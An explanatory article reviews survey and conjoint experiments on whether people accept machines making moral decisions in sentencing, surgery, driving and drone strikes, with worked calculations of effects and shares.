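# What survey experiments show about public acceptance of machines making moral decisions

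## How survey experiments measure acceptance of machine decisions

Research on public acceptance of machine decisions studies whether people think a machine should be allowed to make choices that seriously affect someone's life, freedom or safety. Letting a machine make or help make such a choice is called moral delegation. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which let researchers ask about machines that do not exist yet as well as those in daily use.

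Four kinds of decision come up most often in these experiments. An armed drone's software classifies people as fighters or civilians before it fires. A clinic's program analyses a photograph of a mole and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy. A sentencing algorithm estimates the risk that a convicted burglar will reoffend and sets a prison term to match. A driverless car decides whether to brake or swerve to avoid a cyclist. In each case, researchers can ask respondents whether the machine may make the decision or whether a person should.

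### Polls, vignettes and conjoints

An opinion poll could ask people whether they would accept a computer deciding on prison sentences, but the answers would be hard to use because the question leaves respondents to fill in most of what matters. Among those who answer no, one person might imagine a program that is wrong a third of the time, another might imagine a program that no judge can overrule, and a third might dislike computers in courtrooms whatever their record. Comparing the people who accept with the people who refuse does not help much either, since the two groups probably also differ in age, education and trust in the courts.

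Random assignment avoids this problem. The survey software randomly chooses which version of the question each respondent reads. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured, so a difference in their answers must come from the difference in wording or from chance.

In a vignette experiment, people read one randomly chosen version of a short story and then judge it. Half might read that a sentencing algorithm gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, and half that it gets 20 wrong. The design works well for a change this small, but less well when the change leads readers to assume other differences. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) illustrated this weakness in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* with a study of attitudes to immigration, in which experimenters had changed an immigrant's face, name and home country in a news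 story. Readers could infer schooling, language and religion from those details, so nobody could tell which of them had affected readers' opinions. Replacing "a judge" with "an algorithm" has the same problem, because readers may also suppose that the algorithm is cheaper and faster, or that nobody will hear an appeal.

A conjoint experiment deals with this by varying all the features at once. People choose between options, or rate them, and a computer draws every feature of every option at random. Marketing researchers took up the method in the early 1970s to learn what buyers want in a product. Hainmueller and his co-authors used it to study choices between imaginary American presidential candidates. Each of 311 respondents saw six pairs of candidates who differed in religion, income, age and five other features, picked one from each pair, and rated both from one to seven. Because the features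 vary independently, the researcher can estimate each one's effect separately and compare them all on one scale. In medicine, researchers have used the design to compare how much a program's accuracy and a doctor's presence matter to people.

Conjoints also make people choose between competing features, a kind of trade-off that real decisions usually involve but ordinary survey questions try to avoid. This makes the task harder. Brauner (2026) points out in *From Prompts to Preferences* that some respondents look at one or two striking features and ignore the rest. The usual layout, a table with one row per feature, may also encourage people to weigh features one by one when they would otherwise judge the whole.

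### Calculating an average marginal component effect

The standard result of a conjoint is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when the researcher changes one of its features. Suppose each respondent in a survey sees two sentencing algorithms side by side and must pick one for the local court. The algorithms differ in whether the judge has a human veto, meaning the power to stop or overrule the machine's decision, and in how many sentences in 100 turn out wrong (2, 5 or 10). The six combinations come up equally often, and after thousands of choices the researcher counts how often respondents picked each one.

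| Wrong sentences per 100 | Chosen, with veto | Chosen, without veto | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| 10 | 45% | 15% | +30 |

The veto matters more when the algorithm errs more. Its average marginal component effect is the average of the three differences, each weighted by how often its error rate occurs:

(1/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 30) = 20 percentage points.

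Each percentage in the table is an average over all respondents and all the rival algorithms that the combination was compared with.

The researcher chooses the weights. If real algorithms rarely get 10 sentences in 100 wrong, a researcher might weight the three rows at 80, 10 and 10 per cent. If the rivals stay the same, the same answers then give 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 points. In *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the method, Imai (2020) warned against equal weights unless the researcher can justify them.

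Some researchers report marginal means as well as effects, or in place of them. A marginal mean is how often people choose options that have a given feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study of AI regulation, reports these figures first. Here the marginal mean is 60 per cent with a veto and 40 per cent without, a gap of the same 20 points. The 60 per cent covers all contests, including the half in which the rival also had a veto. An algorithm with a veto can win only 50 per cent of those on average, so the share of people who choose a veto over no veto must be 70 per cent, not 60.

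Neither figure shows whether people want a sentencing algorithm. Respondents had to choose one of two, so on average each option was chosen half the time, however much people disliked both. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2019) explains that an effect measures support relative to a baseline, which here is an algorithm without a veto. To measure the absolute level of support, researchers need to collect ratings or include a human judge among the options.

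### Large effects and majorities

A positive effect does not necessarily mean that most people want a feature. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the effect can even point the opposite way from the majority's preference. Imai's slides reproduce their example of five voters. Three of them want a Republican above all and, between two candidates of the same party, prefer the man. The other two prefer any woman to any man. Each type of candidate (man or woman, Republican or Democrat) runs against the other three. A man beats a woman of his own party by three votes to two, but across all the contests women get 16 of the 30 votes and men get 14, so the effect of being a man is minus one-fifteenth.

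The discrepancy can be much larger. In the sentencing survey, suppose that 40 per cent of respondents always choose an algorithm with a veto over one without. The other 60 per cent choose by error rate and, when the error rates are equal, choose the algorithm without a veto. The effect of a veto is +50 points in the first group but only about −17 in the second, because error rates are equal in only a third of comparisons. The overall effect is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 17, or about +10 points, although 60 per cent of respondents would prefer no veto, other things being equal. With ten possible error rates, ties are rarer and the overall effect rises to +17 points, even though respondents' preferences are the same.

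The average therefore reflects both the direction and the strength of people's preferences. Some political scientists consider this a strength, since real options differ in many ways at once and a weak preference rarely settles a choice. Imai concluded that supporters and critics agree on what the average measures and disagree only about whether it is useful for studying elections. It is a reasonable measure of which feature would win a machine more support, but researchers need a different measure to find out whether most people would consent to the machine.

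An average effect near zero needs similar care, because opposite effects in two groups can cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the example of an immigration conjoint experiment in which country of origin seemed to matter little overall but may have mattered to strongly ethnocentric respondents.

Random errors in people's answers also pull measured effects towards zero. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) gave people the same pair of options twice within a few minutes, and people made the same choice only about 75 per cent of the time. This implies that roughly 15 per cent of recorded choices are the opposite of what the person prefers. Under their proposed correction, an observed effect of 20 points would correspond to a true effect of about 28 points.

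### Permissibility, fairness, trust, choice and blame

"Acceptance" covers several different measurements. In a study of criminal sentencing, for example, researchers may ask whether it is permissible for an algorithm to set the sentence, whether the procedure is fair to the defendant, or how much the respondent trusts the algorithm to decide correctly. They may also ask people to choose between the algorithm and a judge, or describe a sentence that turned out to be a mistake and ask who is to blame.

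One person can give answers to these questions that seem to conflict. Trust is largely an expectation about performance, so someone can trust an algorithm to be accurate and still think that a convicted person has a right to face a human being. A respondent can consider a procedure fair because it treats everyone alike, and impermissible for the same reason, if they think a court should attend to the individual. Choice questions measure only relative preference, since a respondent who finds both the judge and the algorithm unacceptable still has to pick one.

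People assign blame after the event, and it depends on different factors from acceptance. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), says that reactions to a person's harmful mistake depend on how bad it was, whether anyone could have prevented it, and whether it might have been intentional. None of these factors concerns whether a machine should have been given the job. A respondent might think self-driving cars should be allowed and still blame one severely for a crash.

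The respondent's position in the story also matters. Researchers have asked what a driverless car should do in an emergency, and what people would want it to do if they were its passengers, if they were other road users, or if they did not know which they would be. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that these questions can lead to different results. People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, cite work on forecasting in which a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether or how people used the advice.

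### Judging one option or two

Some researchers use joint evaluation, showing each respondent a human and a machine side by side. Others use separate evaluation, showing each respondent only one of them and comparing the groups. The two methods can produce opposite rankings of the same pair. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries, $27 against $19.

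Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, explain the reversal by how easily people can judge each feature in isolation. People can easily see that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence until they can compare it with another. A reference point can partly replace that comparison. If evaluators learn that the average score on a test is 600, an applicant with 610 looks good and one with 590 looks bad. If the average is 500, both look good.

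Error rates are hard to judge in isolation. An algorithm that gets 4 sentences in 100 wrong may sound alarming to a reader who has no idea how often judges go wrong. If the reader also learns that a judge gets 8 in 100 wrong, the algorithm's error rate becomes a point in its favour. Error rates are therefore likely to matter more in joint evaluation, while features that people can judge without a comparison, possibly including the fact that the decider is a machine, are likely to matter more in separate evaluation. Many designs fall between the two. If the same person judges first a human and then a machine, for example, the second judgement is partly a comparison.

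### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human decision to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs as well or better. The condition about performance is the hard part to test. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons people reject an algorithm: they believe it is less able, or they dislike choosing algorithms as such. Someone who refuses a diagnostic program because they expect it to miss more cancers than a doctor would may be mistaken about the program. If they still refuse after learning, and believing, that it misses fewer, their refusal is harder to attribute to a mistake about its performance.

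Researchers disagree about whether people are averse to algorithms by default, partly because of how the experiments were designed. Schaap and colleagues object that some experimenters gave respondents little information about how accurate or expert the algorithm was, or less than they gave about the human, which biases the comparison towards the human. For example, a respondent who reads about "an experienced doctor" and "a computer program" has learned something about the doctor's competence but nothing about the program's.

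### Who should decide, and what to decide

The questions so far concern who should decide, but people also have separate intuitions about what the decision should be, whoever makes it. Bonnefon and colleagues draw a related distinction between implicit and explicit moral machines. An implicit moral machine, such as the program that checks moles, has no moral values built into it, but its mistakes hurt people. An explicit moral machine has to settle a moral conflict as part of its work. Their example is the software that matches kidney donors with patients, which must balance a patient's age against time on the waiting list, distance from the hospital and the chance of finding another donor. People can ask whether either machine should have the job, but for the kidney software they must also ask which patient should come first. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people answered a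 question of this second kind, about whom a driverless car should save.

People's intuitions about which decision is right can be separate from their intuitions about whether a machine should make it. A person may be sure that a car should spare the pedestrian over its passenger and equally sure that no car should make that choice. Someone else may be glad to leave kidney matching to software but have no idea how it should rank the patients.

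The distinction matters when developers choose an alignment target, the values, rules or preferences they design an AI system to follow. Intuitions about what to decide could be written directly into the target, for example as a ranking of patients or a rule for emergencies on the road. Intuitions about who should decide might be included as an instruction to hand certain decisions back to a person, if they are included at all. They might also be a reason not to build the system.

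## One set of experiments across driving, parole, surgery and missile strikes

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, published in 2018 by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports a series of vignette experiments on emergencies on the road, parole, risky surgery and drone strikes. Much of the later research on who should decide builds on it or challenges it. The respondents were people in the United States and Canada who did small paid tasks online, usually for 30 cents, and most experiments had about 120 people for each version of the story. Their ratings reflect opinion before chatbots were in wide use, and most of the machines they read about were computers that calculate.

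In the main experiments, each respondent read about either a human or a machine. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray combined the three answers into one permissibility score, with the last answer reverse-scored.

| Decision | Outcome given to respondents | Machine | Human | Gap |
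|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole | None | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | The strike misses him and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

The human scored higher than the machine in every row, and every machine scored below 3, the middle of the scale. The doctor whose patient died and the officer whose missile killed children also scored below 3, so the scores partly reflect what people thought of the decision. Only the comparison within each row is randomised. Different people rated each row, and the stories differ in more than their subject.

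The parole comparison was also uneven. One group saw a photograph of a committee and read that it consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. The other group saw a picture of a supercomputer called CompNet and read that government agencies used it for calculations, estimates and decisions, but this description didn't mention parole. Both groups also read that parole depends on a convict's remorse and on victims' emotional testimony, which most people would expect a committee to handle better. Schaap and colleagues' complaint about unequal information applies here, and the unequal information may account for some of the 1.62 points.

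### Fixing the outcome

In the driving and parole experiments, respondents did not learn what the machine would decide, so some may have objected only because they expected it to run over more pedestrians or release more dangerous prisoners. Bigman and Gray therefore included the outcome in the surgery and missile stories.

In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably never walk again. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Time is short and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Respondents preferred the doctor, whether Jason died or recovered. Since the decision and its result were the same in both versions, they could not have preferred the doctor for choosing differently.

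In the missile story, a drone over Baghdad spots a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist, and either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. In a further experiment with 485 people, Bigman and Gray varied the ending as well as the decider. In the successful version, the missile kills the terrorist and leaves a few bystanders with minor injuries. Success raised the average rating across both deciders from 2.37 to 3.08. Across both endings, the colonel averaged 3.53 and the computer 1.90, and this gap did not differ significantly between success and failure.

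Knowing the outcome removes only part of the worry about performance. Even after a good result, a respondent could think HealthComp had been lucky with Jason and would do worse than a doctor over a hundred such children. Respondents would need to know the success rates to rule this out, but Bigman and Gray provided those rates only in their last experiments.

The wording of two stories is another problem. In the fatal surgery and the failed strike, Bigman and Gray described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having a great capacity for it. This gave respondents a reason to object, the same one the researchers were testing. When they repeated the failed strike with 243 new people and left those phrases out, the computer scored 1.65 and the colonel 2.77. The gap was 1.12 points, compared with 1.28 in the original, so the wording seems to have mattered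 little. The successful surgery story also left the phrases out, so the machine's higher score there (2.71, against 1.91 when Jason died) could come from the happier ending, the milder description or both.

### Perceived mind as an explanation

Bigman and Gray attributed the aversion to mind perception, the extent to which people see something as able to think and feel. Psychologists call the ability to think "agency", which includes planning and self-control, and the ability to feel pain, fear or happiness "experience". If people believe that moral decisions require both, a computer that seems to have some agency but no experience will look unqualified, however well it calculates.

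Respondents who read about the failed strike attributed less of a mind to the computer than to the colonel. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the colonel 3.62 for agency and 3.28 for experience, and the computer 2.63 and 1.16. Bigman and Gray used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in permissibility was associated with these gaps in perceived mind.

In the failed strike, the computer scored 2.1 points lower than the colonel on experience. Among people who read about the same decider, each additional point on experience went with about 0.4 points more permissibility. Multiplying the two gives 0.86 points. The same calculation for agency, with a gap of 1 point and a slope of 0.2, gives 0.20 points. Together, experience and agency account for 1.06 of the 1.28 points, and the remaining 0.22 is too small to distinguish from zero. The results varied between stories, though. In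 the successful surgery, only agency had a significant share, and in the parole experiment, about 0.6 of the 1.6 points remained after the researchers allowed for both.

Random assignment shows that replacing the colonel with a computer lowers both perceived mind and permissibility, but not that the first drop causes the second, because respondents' views of the computer's mind were not randomly assigned. People who disapproved of the machine may have rated its mind lower as a result, especially in the surgery and missile experiments, where they rated permissibility first. Consistent with this, respondents credited the deciders with more mind after a successful strike (2.89) than after a failed one (2.56), although the outcome has no bearing on whether a colonel or a computer can think or feel. A general attitude, such as liking the decider, could also raise both ratings.

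The slope for experience has a further weakness. Almost everyone gave the computer the lowest possible score, so its ratings hardly varied, and the link between experience and permissibility must come mostly from people who judged the colonel. The analysis depends on the assumption that this link would also hold for a machine.

Bigman and Gray ran a stronger test by varying the perceived mind of a human officer, Colonel Jones, whom they described as high or low in agency and in experience. High agency raised his permissibility rating from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So perceived mind does affect who people think may make the decision, at least among humans.

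Their attempt with a machine, one of three ways they tried to reduce the aversion, was less conclusive. They had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp. One group heard an expressive voice that claimed to have emotions, and the other heard a flat computer voice that claimed to have none. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to feel may also unsettle people, cancelling out any gain in permissibility. A simpler possibility is that the experiment was too small. In the fatal surgery story, one extra point of perceived experience went with about a quarter of a point of permissibility. At that rate, the voice should have added about 0.2 points, which an experiment with 240 people would usually miss.

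*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) later varied the machines' minds directly. In it, 625 people in Britain rated how wrong, harmful and intentional the actions of "Alice" were. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. In one story she digs through an unmarked grave, and in another she turns out to be biased against minority applicants to a university. When judging wrongness, respondents gave more weight to intention than to harm for humans (estimated weights of 0.37 and 0.20), but more to harm than to intention for machines (0.33 and 0.22). Describing a machine as higher in agency moved judgements of it towards the human pattern, but describing it as higher in experience did not.

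This is causal evidence that perceived agency matters, but for a different judgement, since participants weren't asked whether Alice should have had the job. It also fits poorly with the missile experiments, where perceived experience mediated more of the effect than perceived agency did. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) used games played for money and also linked trust in a bot to its perceived agency.

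Making a machine seem to have more of a mind can also have unwelcome effects. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient had the larger effect on how much mind people saw in it, while calling it autonomous had the larger effect on how threatening they found AI. People also assumed a sentient AI was more autonomous, so it is hard to change one belief without changing the other. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the researchers found a correlation between perceived mind and blame but considered it weak evidence of causation, and they then varied perceived mind experimentally. According to the paper's title, perceiving a mind in an AI increases the blame people put on it. People might therefore be more willing to let a machine decide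 if it seems to have more of a mind, but also blame it more when it fails.

### An adviser and an expert

Bigman and Gray also tried giving the machine a smaller role. They asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose a hybrid procedure, in which HealthComp makes a recommendation and Dr Jones makes the final decision. Most people were evidently content for the computer to take part, but 96 of the 100 wanted the doctor to decide. The experiment had no option in which a second doctor gave the advice, so some of the 64 may simply have wanted a second opinion.

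In the remaining attempt, which concerned expertise, 201 people chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp after reading how often each one's decisions turned out well. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose the machine, a clear case of algorithm aversion. When HealthComp succeeded 95 per cent of the time and Dr Jones 75 per cent, 72 per cent chose the machine. This suggests that much of the resistance disappears when people can see that the machine is better. Even so, 28 per cent chose a doctor whose decisions went wrong five times as often.

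The shift disappeared when each person judged only one decision-maker. In this experiment, all respondents read that doctors' decisions succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, then rated either Dr Jones or HealthComp with a success rate of 75 or 95 per cent. The doctor averaged 2.94 and the machine 2.49, and the success rate made no significant difference. A machine with a 95 per cent success rate averaged 2.63, below the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75 per cent rate, but that difference fell just short of significance.

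A better record did not significantly help the human doctor, Dr Jones, either, so people's apparent disregard for accuracy when they judge a single decider is not limited to machines. They may answer the permissibility questions based on who they think is entitled to decide, which a success rate hardly affects, while a choice between two deciders makes them think about the patient's chances.

### When people prefer a computer

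Bigman and Gray chose these stories because they were life-and-death dilemmas or close to it, and acknowledge that they did not test whether people are equally averse to machines making decisions with no moral content. In the same year, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) studied a wider range of decisions in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* They presented 18 scenarios, from criminal sentencing to choosing which advertisements consumers see, to three samples of about 100 people. Respondents marked who should make each decision on a scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans".

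People leaned towards computers for some decisions, such as setting the distance a vehicle keeps from the one in front. The consistent predictors of who preferred computers were how good people thought computers and humans were at complicated tasks, and how much they had heard about computers, or humans, making the decision in question. Age and personality were not consistent predictors. Whether a human could override the computer made no significant difference in any of the three samples.

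That last result seems to conflict with the choice of an advised doctor by 64 people, but the arrangements differ. With a human veto, the computer still decides unless someone steps in, whereas Dr Jones makes the decision himself. Kramer and colleagues also mentioned the veto only as a background condition, while Bigman and Gray offered the advised doctor as one of the options. Samples of about 100 could also have been too small to detect a modest effect of the veto.

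To find out whether familiarity causes acceptance, Kramer and colleagues had 177 people read an article about kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Some versions said that computers already ran some exchanges, some said that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, some said both and some said neither. Preferences moved towards computers by about half a point on a five-point scale. The version with both statements had the largest effect but, oddly, the version with neither seemed to have a larger effect than the versions with only one.

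Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who got one piece of good news noticed that the other was missing, and tested this on 154 more people. Those who imagined hearing from a trusted authority only that computers already coordinated exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. Others, who also imagined hearing that nobody yet had enough data to compare success rates, moved 0.29 points towards humans. This suggests that familiarity helps partly because people take a machine's use as a sign that it works, and that the effect can reverse when they learn that its competence is unproven.

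*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated a machine above a human for one moral task, checking that a company keeps to ethical rules when its executives' pay depends on profits. Customers of an imaginary bank rated the bank 5.24 out of 7 when an AI did the checking and 4.21 when a human did. They also suspected the human of more ulterior motives (4.36 against 3.02). The lack of experience that counted against CompNet may help a machine in this role, because a machine that feels nothing has no bonus to protect.

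The evidence for this explanation has the same gap as the evidence for mind perception. When Nyilasy and colleagues told people that the checker had previously put money before ethics, intentions to buy from the company fell equally whether the checker was an AI or a human. If suspicion about motives produced the AI's advantage, that advantage should have shrunk. A last experiment asked whether the AI or the human would lead to more ethical outcomes, on a scale where 100 meant the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. The kind of task mattered, though people were about evenly split even for enforcement.

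### Replications and more recent results

The closest recent counterpart to the 2018 driving experiment comes from China. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, adapted the permissibility questions and told respondents that the driving system was as proficient as the human driver. One of their two experiments, with 269 people, described a car that has lost control on a cliff road and can either run over two pedestrians or go off the cliff and kill its driver. Before respondents learned what happened, the system scored 2.27 and the human 4.00, a slightly larger gap than in North America. More than half of these respondents reported having experience with fully self-driving vehicles.

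Dong and colleagues then revealed the outcome and asked again, which Bigman and Gray had not done. The gap halved, to 2.65 for the system and 3.50 for the human. Most of the change came from the version in which the car hits the pedestrians. The rating of a human driver who saved himself by hitting them fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the rating of a system that saved its driver rose from 2.24 to 2.77, leaving the two almost level. Respondents may have held the human's self-interest against him, much as Nyilasy and colleagues' customers suspected the human checker. In the other experiment, where the choice was between one pedestrian and two, the outcome did not significantly change the gap.

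The aversion therefore seems to exist in at least one other country, but the 2018 effects were unusually large. Bigman and Gray's gaps ranged from 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread) for the successful surgery to 1.6 for driving and parole. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results on consumers' reactions to AI from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people, and found an average aversion of only 0.21 standard deviations. It was stronger in transport and public safety, weaker in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent years. This trend is a good reason not to treat ratings from 2018 as current, but it does not prove that people have come to accept machines deciding on parole or missile strikes, because many of the experiments concern ordinary products and services.

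MIT Sloan reports that another review, covering more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Jason's surgery and a parole hearing both plausibly call for such treatment. On this account, people could prefer Dr Jones to HealthComp because they expect HealthComp to overlook what is particular about Jason, whether or not they care that it feels nothing.

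Experiments with current AI systems have mostly concerned advice. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), people preferred the moral assessments of language models, the systems behind chatbots, but were less likely to agree with an assessment if they believed a machine had written it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments by Myers and Everett. The 2,604 participants were especially wary of AI advisers that reasoned in a utilitarian way, by weighing total benefit and harm. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found people more willing to listen. These results are more relevant to machines advising, which most people already accepted in 2018, than to machines deciding.

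Hüholt and Szech (2026) did study handing over the decision itself, with real consequences. Their participants faced a choice about donations modelled on the trolley problem, in which a person can sacrifice a few people to save more. Hüholt and Szech found higher rates of delegation to AI whether they presented the choice positively or negatively. Their participants were giving up their own decision, whereas Bigman and Gray's were judging as outsiders whether a computer should decide someone else's fate.

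## Lethal force: how error rates change support for autonomous drones

Bigman and Gray asked respondents to judge a computer that had fired a missile in Baghdad. Respondents knew whether the missile had hit its target, but not how often such a computer hits the wrong people. Later researchers gave respondents this error rate when asking about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them.

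In an early survey, in 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons, without giving details about how well the weapons would work. *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, published in openDemocracy, reports that 55 per cent were opposed, 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. Nearly 40 per cent of the opponents chose the most negative answer available. Half the respondents read about "lethal robots" and half read about weapons in dry military language, but the wording made almost no difference. Opponents most often wrote that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation, while supporters most often wrote that the weapons would protect American troops.

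Both reasons depend partly on predictions about how the weapons would perform, so different information might change people's minds. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment that tested this. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons would protect US troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Among people given no such information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more useful.

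In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios covered only the possible advantages of autonomous weapons. The weapons did not malfunction or kill civilians in any of them. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's survey had already established that people were opposed, so the informative test was whether anything would weaken that opposition. He agreed that a version in which autonomous weapons performed worse was worth testing, and expected it to increase opposition.

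Horowitz also noted that when a survey asks about autonomous weapons on their own, someone who says no may object to weapons in general. One solution is to offer two weapons that differ in who picks the target.

### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, surveyed 999 American adults recruited online in June 2022. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had received intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander was choosing between two drones. A human pilot controlled the first remotely and would decide what its missile should hit. A computer program controlled the second and, once activated, would make that decision without further human input. Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians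 for insurgents.

The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of five versions. The control version had no further information. The other four included data from previous operations on how often each drone misidentified civilians. In two, the risk was the same for both drones, and one of these added that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. In the other two, the piloted drone's risk was higher, modestly in one and much higher in the other. Rosendorf and colleagues kept the stated risks low because a strike that was likely to kill civilians might seem indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They based the figures partly on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

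Respondents then said which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the two, so in the main results even a respondent who wanted no strike counts as favouring one drone.

### From odds ratios to percentages

In the control group, 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues reported the other results mainly as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a choice (the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not) in two groups. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 2.01 times as high in the equal-risk group as in the control group. They were 10.24 times as high when the piloted drone was modestly riskier as when the risks were equal, and 1.24 times as high when it was much riskier as when it was modestly riskier.

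To turn these into percentages, start with the control group, whose odds are 7 ÷ 93, or 0.075. Multiplying by each ratio in turn gives the odds in the next group, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the share:

- Equal risk: 0.075 × 2.01 = 0.151, and 0.151 ÷ 1.151 = 13 per cent.
- Piloted drone modestly riskier: 0.151 × 10.24 = 1.55, and 1.55 ÷ 2.55 = 61 per cent.
- Piloted drone much riskier: 1.55 × 1.24 = 1.92, and 1.92 ÷ 2.92 = 66 per cent.

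These figures are slightly off because the 7 per cent is rounded. The sizes of the groups allow a closer calculation, since each share must correspond to a whole number of people. Only one set of whole numbers reproduces all the published ratios:

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 16 of 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 28 of 202 | 14% |
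| Equal, and officers are accountable | 31 of 189 | 16% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 117 of 188 | 62% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 137 of 204 | 67% |

The share rose from 14 to 62 per cent, which is about four and a half times as many people, not ten times as many, as the odds ratio of 10 might suggest. This is still a very large effect for one piece of information. The last increase, from 62 to 67 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

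The first increase is less certain than the large jump to 62 per cent. It was statistically significant in the main analysis, but it amounts to about 13 more people choosing the autonomous drone than the control group's rate would predict. It was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who could not recall the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the US population. The jump to 62 per cent remained significant in both checks.

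The pattern closely resembles the one in the choice between Dr Jones and HealthComp, where few people chose the machine until it had the better record. That shift disappeared when each person judged only one decider. Nobody in the drone experiment judged the autonomous drone alone, so the result may not apply to someone who hears only that their government has bought a weapon with a 5 per cent error rate.

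If the shares reflect how much of a safety advantage different people require, about 14 per cent of the sample would choose the autonomous drone with no advantage, and another 48 per cent prefer a human pilot but would not accept even a modestly higher risk to civilians to have one. About a third would keep the pilot even if the piloted drone were much more likely to hit the wrong people. On this reading, many of the 86 per cent who chose the pilot at equal risk had only a slight preference, which was enough to decide the choice because the risks were the same.

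No version of the experiment made the autonomous drone the riskier option. Carpenter noticed the same gap in Horowitz's experiment. Only 7 per cent of the control group chose the autonomous drone, so support had little room to fall. Testing a riskier autonomous drone would be more useful in an experiment where support starts higher.

### What people assume about errors

Respondents in the control group had to rely on their own assumptions about how often each drone makes mistakes. To measure these assumptions, Rosendorf and colleagues gave the control story to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the risk at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was relatively safer were more likely to choose it.

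Part of the aversion therefore rests on a factual belief that the autonomous drone is more likely to kill the wrong people. Written answers in the main experiment support this. Most people in the control group who chose the piloted drone mentioned such concerns, and one wrote that AI was not yet advanced enough to distinguish between targets.

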